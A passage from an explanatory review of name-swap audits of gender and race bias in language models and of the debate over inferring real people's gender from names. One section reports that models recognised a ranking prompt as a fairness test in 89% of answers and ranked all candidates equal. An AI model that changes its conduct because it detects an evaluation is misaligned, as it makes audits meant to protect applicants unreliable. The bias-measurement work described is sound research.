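| Llama 2 13B | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.07 | 1.0 | 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.015 |

With the usual significance cut-off of 0.05, testing with names and testing with pronouns lead to the same conclusion for three of the six models on hiring, three on pay, and five on qualifications.

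This exaggerates the disagreement. Llama 2 70B's values for hiring, 0.13 and 0.047, fall on opposite sides of the cut-off but provide fairly similar evidence. The pronoun test for hiring also seems to compare all three sets of pronouns at once, so Gemini's low value could reflect how it treated "they/them" candidates.

The pay gap was also about twice as large with pronouns as with gendered names for Llama 2 7B and Mistral. Perhaps "(she/her)" is a clearer signal than "Taylor". The two lists also cover different periods. The gendered names were popular for babies born in the 2000s, while the neutral ones come from records going back to 1910 and include Marion, Ollie and Johnnie. Leslie, now mostly a girls' name, is on the neutral list because those records combine a century of births.

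The pronoun test, however, has the important advantage of giving the same 25 names to women and men. If a model associates the name Ollie with old age or Peyton with wealth, this affects "she/her" and "he/him" candidates alike. In the test with gendered names, every woman's name is different from every man's.

### What else a name suggests

Suppose that a model scores a résumé 0.2 points higher, on average, with women's names than with men's. If the influences on its score simply add up, then

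measured gap = G + (O_w − O_m) + noise.

G is the effect of the gender that the names suggest. O_w is the average effect of everything else that the women's names suggest, and O_m is the same for the men's names. Researchers want to know G, but the test measures G combined with these other effects. If the women's names sound younger than the men's and the model prefers younger applicants, the gap can be 0.2 even if G is zero.

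People associate first names with much more than gender. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) reports ratings of 336 American first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. The ratings varied widely even among names associated with the same race and gender. A researcher who picks a few women's names and a few men's names is therefore likely to be comparing more than gender.

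Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred social class from applicants' names. But Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues found that people infer class as well as race, using data from five surveys with about 11,500 respondents (*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, 2022). Both findings could be right, since people may associate a name with a class when asked in a survey but not act on it when they read a résumé.

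People also infer age from names. Johfre tested how people perceive 228 American names and found that most of them gave a strong impression of age, and that people were much more likely to perceive older-sounding names as White than as Black. The ages people guessed were a poor match for the actual average birth years of people with those names, so women's and men's names chosen from the same decade of birth records may not sound equally old.

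The study of name preferences by Bhetwal and colleagues separates the effect of gender from that of decade of birth. In half of the rounds, language models chose between a woman's name and a man's name from the same decade, either the 1980s or the 2010s. In the other half, the two names had the same gender but came from different decades. In a statistical analysis of both effects, the odds of choosing the first name were 1.3 to 2.2 times as high when the second was a man's, depending on the language model. Gender had a larger effect than decade in four of the five language models for which the study gives results, so age alone doesn't explain the preference for women's names.

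The preference for older names is less clearly a bias. Several of the sentences concern events such as a 45th birthday or a 20th school reunion, which nobody born in the 2010s has had, so choosing the name from the 1980s is good reasoning in those cases. Filling in a blank is also quite a different task from judging a résumé.

Whether these associations matter depends on the conclusion being drawn. If a hiring system scores Mary below John on the same résumé, it is unfair to an applicant called Mary, whether the cause is her apparent gender, age or class. The cause matters when researchers claim that the system discriminates by gender, or when they try to fix the unfairness.

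A third possible conclusion is that women as a group do worse. To test this, it would make sense to weight each name by how many applicants have it and keep its associations with age and class, because real applicants' names have them too. A test restricted to strongly gendered names would also miss women called Taylor and many women whose Chinese names are written in Pinyin.

### When different cues disagree

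If a model responds to gender itself, it should respond similarly to a woman's name and to the statement that the user is a woman. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of assumption with 14.8 million prompts. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether something was illegal, and were written so that the right answer didn't depend on race or gender.

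The tests signalled race and gender with first names, earlier conversations or explicit descriptions such as "a Black male", and also used dialect to signal race. The names came from three lists, each with 50 names for every combination of race (Black or White) and gender (male or female). The models tested were Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

For each prompt, Tonneau and colleagues calculated how much a cue changed the answer:

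change = average answer with the cue − average answer without it.

They then measured whether two cues for the same group changed the answers to the same prompts in the same way. A correlation of 1 means the changes followed the same pattern, and 0 means they were unrelated. For race, the average correlation was about 0.99 between different lists of names, 0.84 between names and explicit descriptions, 0.7 between earlier conversations and other cues, and 0.49 between dialect and other cues. The results for gender, which did not include dialect, were similar.

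The correlation of 0.99 between name lists may not show that they are interchangeable, because Black names and White names also changed the answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. Both correlations are probably due in large part to the effect of adding *any* name to the prompt. The agreement of 0.84 between names and descriptions may be partly due to a similar effect, because both appeared in the same kind of note about the user.

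The comparison between groups is more relevant to bias. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues showed gender differences in opposite directions, by more than the margin of error. These eight include all three tests of salary advice. The differences were small. In legal advice from Llama, for instance, the ratio of "yes" answers for women to those for men ranged from 0.990 to 1.032, depending on the cue.

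A study that used only one cue would have reached a different result from the majority of cues about 23% of the time for gender and 32% for race. Results from names always matched the majority on gender. This is weaker support for names than it seems, because the three lists of names appear to count as three separate cues out of six or seven, so they largely determined the majority result.

Tonneau and colleagues also checked whether the models noticed the cues, though only for race. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified 99% of users described as Black, but only 9% to 36% of those with names typical of Black Americans, depending on the list of names. OLMo 2 identified none of the users with such names. In seven of the nine combinations, the race the model guessed helped predict its answer and had a larger effect than the race the researchers meant to signal. Researchers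 therefore need to check that a model can distinguish two groups before concluding that it treats them equally.

### Thirty-six comparisons without a clear difference

More recent models may show much less bias of this kind. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They specified their main test before collecting any data. They wanted to know whether a result from an earlier study of charitable aid would replicate. In that study, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side.

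They used 12 applications in each domain and 40 full names from the database by Elder and Hayes, five for each combination of four races and two genders. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time. This gave

3 domains × 4 groups × 3 formats = 36 planned comparisons.

The test compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants each with White applicants, and women with men. Nine of the 36 comparisons therefore concerned gender.

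With a cut-off of 0.05, about two of 36 comparisons would look significant by chance even if the models treated everyone alike. Vohra and Ravikiran corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k / 36,

where k is its place in the order. That comparison and all those before it count as significant. None of the 36 did. Gerszberg and colleagues describe no such correction. Their smallest p-values would survive one, but those just under 0.05 might not.

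This result is informative only if the test could have found a difference. For Black and White applicants in hiring, the test could reliably detect a gap of 0.064 rating points, or about half a percentage point in the shortlisting rate. The comparison of women and men used more names on each side, so it should be at least about as sensitive. The models shortlisted 56% of applicants, so a preference for women as strong as the 14.5% in the older models would have produced a gap of several percentage points. The test should easily have detected a gap that large.

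Rankings were less precise. The original hiring test could reliably detect only differences of about a quarter of a position or more, though extra data later lowered this threshold to 0.07 of a position for Black and White applicants.

The study also found a problem with showing a model the same application under four names at once: the models ranked all four candidates equal every time. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what the request was for, 89% of the answers described it as a test of fairness or bias. But the models also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties may have occurred because the applications were otherwise identical. For the rankings they used as results, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed applications of different quality and balanced the names across them.

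Assigning names to applications can introduce errors even in a careful test. In an extra experiment with reworded instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but Black names happened to appear on weaker applications in that part of the data. The gap vanished when the researchers compared the same applications. Gerszberg and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every name to every application.

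Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that the names they used also suggest class, and that they didn't check how the models interpreted them. If a model failed to recognise some names as Black or female, its equal scores would be weak evidence of equal treatment. Tonneau and colleagues' findings suggest that this problem is more serious for race than for the gender associated with common American names.

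### Making a name-swap test more reliable

Using many names per group reduces the influence of any one name. If the other associations of names shift scores randomly, with a standard deviation of *s*, then the error they add to a comparison of *k* women's names with *k* men's names has a standard deviation of

s × √(2 / k).

If *s* is 0.3 points, this is 0.42 with one name per gender, 0.19 with five and 0.07 with 40. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumé summaries, uses 40 first names for each combination of race and gender, and gives women and men of the same race the same surname. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, removing any single name made almost no difference.

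Using more names doesn't help if women's and men's names differ systematically in other associations, such as age. If the women's names on a list sound five years younger than the men's on average, a longer list of the same kind will preserve that difference.

Another safeguard is to use only names with a very strong gender association. Suppose a model takes each name on the women's list for a woman's with probability *q*, takes each name on the men's list for a man's with the same probability, and acts on its guess. Then

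measured gap = (2q − 1) × true gap.

If *q* is 0.75, the measured gap is only half of the true gap, while at 0.99 it is 98%. For a test based on the party game Werewolf, *Ethical Considerations of Large Language Models in Game Playing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) considered only names that were over 99% male or female in US birth records and also scored above 99% on a gender-guessing tool. It used the seven most popular names that qualified: Scott, Timothy, Kenneth, Keith, Judith, Mildred and Elizabeth.

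These names are hardly ambiguous, but Mildred and Judith probably sound older than Scott. Three women's names are also too few to separate the effect of gender from the effects of the individual names. Zhang and colleagues also treat a change in a player's decision after the player gets a name as a sign of discrimination. Adding any name might change the decision, so comparing women's names with men's would give better evidence.

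A name-swap test depends on what the model associates with a name, and birth records only show who has it. Researchers can ask the model directly. Jahara, Dredze and Levy (2025), in *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles*, asked four models whether people with common American names were men or women. They used three wordings and took the majority answer, which matched the name lists for 98% to 100% of names, so the models know the association. But the models had to choose "man" or "woman", so the check doesn't measure how sure they were. It also doesn't show whether a model uses the association when it reads a résumé, or what age or class it associates with a name.

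None of these steps measures how much a model's answers vary when the input stays the same. If a model reverses 9% of its decisions when it sees the same résumé twice, then reversing 9% after a name swap is no evidence of bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) recommends measuring this variation first and using several names per group.

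Names can suggest class and age as well as gender, so the best way to isolate gender is to also test a cue that doesn't share those associations, such as pronouns. If "Jordan (she/her)" gets a lower salary offer than "Jordan (he/him)", the class or age that "Jordan" suggests can't easily explain the difference. If women's names also get lower offers than men's, gender is the most plausible explanation for both results. The pay gaps that Gerszberg and colleagues found in Llama 2 7B and 70B meet this standard.

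But a second cue has its own associations. A model may take pronouns on a résumé as a sign of the applicant's politics, and it may answer more cautiously when a prompt states someone's race or gender outright. Young and Matthews used both names and explicit descriptions in a test of pain treatment, and with either cue they found no difference between groups that remained significant after correction. But their first study, which had two names per group, couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in how often models recommended opioids. Tests with two different cues can both find no difference because neither is precise enough to detect one.

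## Two proposals on when inferring gender from names is justified

A hiring test that swaps "Mary" for "John" on an invented applicant's résumé doesn't label any real person, but a count of women in science may assign a gender to millions. In 2024, Gautam and colleagues proposed a scale for separating acceptable uses of names from unacceptable ones. In August 2026, Dong and Wang proposed a more permissive rule in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*. Researchers who use names usually give much shorter justifications, often only a sentence or two.

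### The reasons researchers usually give

Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, read 176 papers on gender bias in NLP. They collected 126 of these in 2020 and randomly sampled the other 50 from a second search in 2021. Of all 176 papers, 159 treated gender as binary, 86 never clearly defined it, and 29 used first names as a proxy for it.

Some researchers appeal to precedent, as Veloso and Schütze did for GKnow in May 2026. Devinney and colleagues found older papers that also did this, adopting two genders to follow the literature or to stay compatible with existing datasets. Precedent is a fair reason if the aim is to compare results, since that is easier when studies label names the same way, but it is not evidence that the labels are right.

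Other studies infer gender from names because names are available, and acknowledge a limitation. In *The Tilted Playing Field for Women in Science*, Rusti, Hussain and colleagues (2026) inferred gender for about 4.3 million of 6.5 million authors and listed possible classification error as a limitation. Readers learn from this that some labels may be wrong, but not how many, or whether the errors could have produced the result.

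Working around a limitation can also cause new problems. *The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact* (December 2025) acknowledges that Genderize.io does poorly with Chinese and Korean names, so it leaves out authors with the most common Chinese and Korean surnames. It also drops any other author whom the tool can't label, but keeps the paper. The study would therefore count a team of two men and a woman with an unrecognised name as two men.

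About a fifth of the papers in Devinney and colleagues' first group, and about a third in the second, acknowledged that gender isn't binary without changing their methods to match. The acknowledgement was usually a sentence or two in a footnote or the limitations section.

Another justification is that the chosen names are very strongly associated with one gender. Zhang and colleagues relied on this in August 2025, when they picked names for their Werewolf test that were over 99% male or female in US records. Few people with such names are exceptions, at least in the population those records cover, and a language model has likely learned the association. Devinney and colleagues warn that limiting a study to such names skews it towards the cultural majority, for whom the data exist.

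Finally, some researchers say that they are studying associations and not people. Kalhor and Bahrak wrote in September 2025 that they used names to study stereotypes in language models, not anyone's gender identity. That was true of their study, because the people in it were fictional. *Gender and the Production of Research Impact* (August 2026) similarly describes its labels as name-based classifications and not observations of gender identity, but it applies them to real researchers. Taken literally, this disclaimer means that the study can only compare people with typically female names and people with typically male names. Any conclusion about women needs separate evidence that the names match the researchers' genders.

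Devinney and colleagues distinguish between individuals and groups for a similar reason. A study that assigns a gender to a particular author may misgender that author. Using a list of names to represent women in general doesn't carry quite the same risk, though they still consider names unreliable and recommend combining many of them. They also reject the idea that a name alone can make a pronoun or title wrong. For example, calling Elizabeth II a king would misgender her, but "King Elizabeth" is the right title for a character in the *Pirates of the Caribbean* films.

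### What Gautam and colleagues allow

Gautam and colleagues ask first whether a researcher wants to study names, or people via their names. Their answer gives a scale with three levels:

- It is acceptable to study what models associate with names, such as whether a model links "Madeleine" with kindness or "Marius" with "he".
- It is marginally acceptable to draw conclusions about gender bias from invented people whom the researcher assumes to be, say, all women.
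- It is unacceptable to draw conclusions about who real people are from their names alone, without asking them.

Studies that use invented people are only marginally acceptable. A wrong label can't hurt an invented person, but the study still repeats the assumption that a certain name makes someone a woman. Gautam and colleagues think this entrenches a mistaken popular theory of names.

They also accept studies of how readers perceive a name, provided that the researcher doesn't treat those perceptions as universal. They repeat Weitman's 1981 advice to draw conclusions about the groups who give names, not the people who bear them. Researchers can learn something about a generation of parents from a rise in gender-neutral names, but they can't learn the gender of any of the children from it.

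They also ask whether the researcher is describing or prescribing. A study can show that a model links "Marius" with "he", as most people do. Saying that a model *should* make this link goes further and reinforces a norm. GKnow does this when it scores "she" as the right answer after "Mary". Its search for the circuits that process names would be acceptable on the scale, but its scoring is harder to defend.

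Four of their objections concern validity:

- Nobody can measure the error in a set of labels without asking the people concerned.
- Both common ways of handling uninformative names distort the results.
- Names measure some aspects of gender better than others, and researchers often confuse those aspects.
- A classification system partly creates the results that it seems to find.

They also raise five ethical objections. The most direct is that errors hurt people. Misgendering damages a person's dignity and autonomy, and using names to identify members of a persecuted ethnic or religious group can threaten their safety. Errors also harm some groups more than others. A tool with two gender labels is wrong about almost every non-binary person. In the survey by Lockhart and colleagues, tools that guess race misidentified 55% to 75% of people who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern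 and North African, compared with under 10% of white, Chinese and Korean people.

They also worry about how such research represents people. Sorting everyone into two groups makes non-binary people look like a novelty. Names can also carry other stereotypes. In Germany, for example, people associate "Kevin" with a lower social class. Treating Western names as the standard is culturally insensitive and overlooks people in China who use English words such as "Billboard" or "Pray" as names. Finally, they object to the imbalance of power between the researcher, who chooses the label, and the person labeled, who has to seek any correction.

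Gautam and colleagues say in their limitations section that they didn't survey NLP papers systematically, so they can't tell how common these problems are. Devinney and colleagues found that about one in six bias papers used first names as a proxy for gender. This only partly fills the gap, because their figures don't separate labeling real people by name from using names only to represent a group. Gautam and colleagues would judge these two uses quite differently.

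### Legitimacy and validity

Dong and Wang begin with two intuitions that seem to conflict. It can be wrong to assume a stranger's gender. But when a woman walks into a room at a computer science conference and feels that nearly everyone there is a man, she has noticed something real, even though she hasn't asked anyone their gender.

They resolve this by separating legitimacy from validity. A prediction is illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, which includes having others recognise it. Such a prediction has no authority to override what a person says. Validity is how well a measure captures what a study is meant to find out. A repressive state's method for identifying the people it wants to mistreat could be very accurate and still be illegitimate.

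Dong and Wang hold that every prediction of gender is illegitimate to some degree, even when correct, because it treats gender as something outsiders can work out. In their usage, an illegitimate prediction can still be justified. They model this on the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's account of rights, in which any restriction of a right needs a justification, and only an unjustified restriction violates the right.

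Dong and Wang reserve the term "gender imputation" for predictions whose purpose is to measure or describe disparities between groups. Under this definition, an advertiser who used the same software to target individuals would be predicting gender but not imputing it.

They illustrate the two ideas with four ways of studying employment:

| Source of gender data | Used to study pay gaps | Used to study bias among online recruiters |
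|---|---|---|
| People's own reports | Legitimate and valid | Legitimate but invalid |
| Perceived gender, predicted from online photos | Illegitimate and invalid | Illegitimate but valid |

The recruiter example supports their point well, since recruiters react to what they see. The pay example is less convincing. Managers also perceive the people whose pay they set, so perceived gender is relevant there too. For most people the two sources would agree, and a large pay gap would probably show up in both.

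Their other distinction comes from the writer Julia Serano. *Traditional sexism* targets women and femininity, while *oppositional sexism* targets people who depart from gender norms. Recruiters who reject Mary because they don't want to hire women show traditional sexism. Rejecting "Mary (he/him)" because the pronouns don't seem to match the name is oppositional sexism. A name list can help measure traditional sexism, but it is nearly useless for oppositional sexism because it puts everyone called Mary in the same group. Dong and Wang add that imputation itself always does some oppositional harm.

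A trans woman may lose a job because an employer dislikes trans people or because the employer dislikes women, so measuring traditional sexism can help her too.

Dong and Wang argue that researchers may impute gender only if doing so brings benefits that no other reasonable method could, and that they must keep the harm as small as possible. A valid measurement counts as a benefit only if it leads to awareness or action.

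### Four objections and the answers to them

Gautam and colleagues object that researchers can't know their error rate without self-reports, and that a rate from one population doesn't apply to another. Dong and Wang respond by limiting the question to the gender readers perceive from a written name. For such studies, they suggest using annotators with a relevant background, such as recruiters at English-speaking companies. This works for a study of how recruiters screen résumés. It doesn't answer the objection for studies that need to know who is actually a woman, because recruiters can only report the gender they would infer from a name like Mary, even when the person is a man.

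For uninformative names, Dong and Wang recommend using a probability instead of a label, and reporting only totals or averages. In a head count, this works if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 90% of the people with a score of 0.9 really are women. It can work badly for a gap between women and men. Suppose that 100 applicants have a name whose bearers are 90% women, and another 100 have a name whose bearers are 10% women. An employer calls back 20% of the women and 30% of the men, a gap of ten percentage points. The mostly female name then gets

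90 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.3 = 21 callbacks,

and the mostly male name gets 29. Labelling everyone by majority gives rates of 21% and 29%, a gap of eight points. With probabilities as weights, the estimated rate for women is

(0.9 × 21 + 0.1 × 29) / 100 = 21.8%,

and the rate for men is 28.2%, so the gap shrinks to 6.4 points. The continuous estimate is further from the truth than the crude labels are, although the probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

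There is a way to recover the right answer. If *w* and *m* are the callback rates for women and men, then

0.9*w* + 0.1*m* = 21% and 0.1*w* + 0.9*m* = 29%,

which gives 20% and 30%. But this assumes that the employer treats women with either name alike. An employer who never meets the applicants and judges only by name would treat the ten men with the mostly female name exactly like the women. The callbacks could still be 21 and 29, but the effect of perceived gender would then be eight points, and the majority labels would give the right answer. A researcher therefore can't choose the best calculation before deciding which aspect of gender the study is about.

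Dong and Wang respond best to the objection that researchers confuse those aspects of gender. They want each study to name one narrow concept and collect data that fit it. People might take a woman called Alex for a man when they read her name, and for a woman when they see her. A study of résumé screening therefore needs the gender people infer from her name, while a study of interviews needs the gender they infer from her appearance. The two papers agree on this point, since Gautam and colleagues concede that names may be a more valid measure of perception than of identity.

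The remaining objection is that categories shape results, since a study that sorts people into women and men can't find discrimination against non-binary people. Dong and Wang reply that every study of discrimination depends on categories, and that researchers must weigh the flaws against failing to identify discrimination at all. Here they concede the objection more than they answer it. Probabilities don't help either, because a score of 0.5 for "Alex" means that half the people with the name are women, not that any of them is non-binary.

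### A résumé test

Gerszberg and colleagues had language models judge the same résumés under common women's and men's names. They assume the models link those names with a gender, without assigning a gender to any real applicant themselves.

Where this experiment falls on Gautam and colleagues' scale depends on how the conclusion is worded. "The models hired Emily more often than Jacob" would be a statement about names, and clearly acceptable. "The models are 14.5% more likely to hire a woman" is marginal because it treats the invented Emily as a woman. Gerszberg and colleagues use this second kind of wording. The experiment is the same either way, so in this case the scale mostly affects how researchers describe their results.

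Dong and Wang's rule also permits the test, because nobody suffers the indignity of a wrong label and perceived gender from a written name is the right concept for résumé screening. They note that what usually matters is the perception of whoever might discriminate. In this test, a language model might discriminate, so human recruiters would be the wrong annotators, and the researcher should check what the model associates with each name.

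The benefit is also fairly concrete. Gerszberg and colleagues point out that New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and an audit can lead an employer to change or drop a tool.

But under Dong and Wang's rule, unlike the scale, it matters whether there was a reasonable alternative. Gerszberg and colleagues also ran a version with neutral names and stated pronouns, which doesn't infer anyone's gender from a name. The version with gendered names is probably still justified, because many résumés have a name and no pronouns, and an employer needs to know how a model treats those. The version with pronouns includes "they/them", so it can test for a form of oppositional sexism that gendered names can't.

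### A count of authors

Rusti and colleagues studied whether working at a prestigious university helps women as much as men, using nearly 5 million papers from 1980 to 2024. Their main measure is

A(*k*, *x*) = P(more than *x* papers, at a top-*k* institution) / P(more than *x* papers, elsewhere).

Authors at the top ten institutions were about four times as likely as others to have more than 100 papers in leading journals and conferences, so A(10, 100) is about 4. Rusti and colleagues calculated the measure separately for each gender, comparing women only with other women. Women gained about as much as men from the most elite institutions, but less from those below the top 100.

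Labelling errors could matter a good deal among the most prolific researchers. Only 51 women and 293 men at the top ten institutions had more than 125 papers. If the method labels 2% of men as women, about six of those 51 are men.

Under Gautam and colleagues' rule, this study is unacceptable because it draws conclusions about real people from their names. Adding a sentence about classification error doesn't change that. Dong and Wang agree about the ethics, writing that nothing substantively reduces the illegitimacy of predicting real people's gender from names.

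They would also want to know which concept of gender the names stand for. Scientists who write papers together often know each other, so the impression a written name makes on a stranger doesn't shape their collaborations. Gender identity would be relevant, but Dong and Wang think nobody can predict it. The best fit is probably what they call gendered social position, meaning how others view and treat a person, but a researcher would have to show that names indicate it.

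In *Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry*, Holmberg Sainte-Marie and Larivière (2025) avoid labelling authors by studying the names themselves. They criticise what they call entity conflation, in which researchers take data about a first name and attribute the result to a person. They scored each name by how many men and women in the database Wikidata have it. For papers from 2010 to 2019 by authors at American institutions, they compared the share of papers and the share of citations for names in each part of the scale. Only clearly masculine names had a larger share of citations than of papers.

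This comes close to what Gautam and colleagues accept, and Holmberg Sainte-Marie and Larivière openly accept the limitation that their results concern names and not directly the people who bear them. But a score for a name can't show whether papers by authors called Mary lose citations because readers react to the name or because most of these authors are women. The method also can't show how many authors are women.

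The two proposals differ on whether an improved version of the original study would be justified. In this version, the team would use probabilities, check them against the self-reports of a sample of authors, state which aspect of gender it was measuring, and publish only group results. Dong and Wang would allow this if it brought a benefit that no other reasonable method could. Gautam and colleagues' position is less clear. They say that nobody should take name-based results seriously without an analysis of self-reports, which might suggest that a checked estimate could be acceptable. But they also call any attempt to infer someone's identity from a name unacceptable, and make an exception only if the researcher asks the specific people concerned.

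### The cost of not measuring

The weakest step in Gautam and colleagues' argument is the one from "researchers can't measure the error without asking people" to "researchers must ask everyone". Asking a sample is enough to estimate an error rate. One could reply that a researcher who surveys a sample no longer needs the names, since 10,000 random answers would give the share of women to within about one percentage point. That is true only if women and men are equally likely to answer. If 40% of authors are women, and 16% of the women but only 12% of the men respond, the survey will put women at

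(0.4 × 0.16) / (0.4 × 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.12) = 47%.

A seven-point error is larger than the one- or two-point errors that name lists produced in comparable examples. Combining the two methods would count women more accurately than either method alone. The survey would supply the name list's error rates for women and men separately, and the researcher could use those rates to correct the count based on names. The rates stay accurate even if women answer more often, as long as respondents of each gender have names typical of that gender in the field. A strict reading of Gautam and colleagues' rule forbids combining the methods this way.

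Their stronger argument is ethical and doesn't depend on error rates. In *Nonbinary Systems* (2020), Strauss, Borges and colleagues, most of them non-binary planetary scientists, write that name-based studies either misclassify people like them or exclude them, and that neither outcome is acceptable. They urge researchers to rely on voluntary self-identification. Surveys that let space scientists identify their own gender found that between 0.5% and 13% were non-binary, though the highest figure comes from attendees of a single conference. Correcting a name-based count can't recover these people. Yet Strauss and colleagues still recommend a software package for cases where automated classification is unavoidable.

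Gautam and colleagues reject the trade-off, and write that misrepresenting people who are already marginalised isn't acceptable even in the name of fairness. But they don't estimate what would be lost if researchers stopped inferring gender from names. The interviews and case studies they suggest instead can show how discrimination happens, but not how widespread it is. Leaving a gap in hiring or citations unmeasured harms women, including trans women.

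Dong and Wang consider this downside but don't show how large it is. Their clearest example is a federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which used imputed race in 2013 to look for discrimination in car loans because US law had restricted lenders from collecting data on borrowers' race. Companies and politicians who wanted to limit the agency's powers then attacked its estimates as statistically invalid. Dong and Wang conclude that treating imputation as always invalid could help people who don't want lenders checked for discrimination. That may be true, but the consequences of believing that imputation is invalid have no bearing on whether a particular estimate is valid.

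The example also shows how demanding their rule is. The agency had the power to act on what it found, and lenders couldn't ask about gender. A study of scientific authors usually meets neither condition, since it may never lead to any action and journals could ask new authors for their gender. For papers from 1980 there is often no one left to ask, so the case for inferring gender from names is stronger. Dong and Wang leave each researcher to weigh these things, so people who want to publish a study also judge whether its benefits justify it.

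Imputation can also miss discrimination that it appears to measure. A tool that can't recognise Chinese women's names in Pinyin will miss any disadvantage specific to these women, and a small overall gap may falsely reassure readers. The harm of leaving discrimination unmeasured therefore supports inferring gender from names only where a group's names indicate gender.

Self-reports carry their own privacy risk. Strauss and colleagues warn that planetary science is so small that demographic data alone can identify a person, especially someone in more than one marginalised group. A journal that asks its authors about gender would need to let them decline to answer, and to publish only totals large enough to hide individuals.
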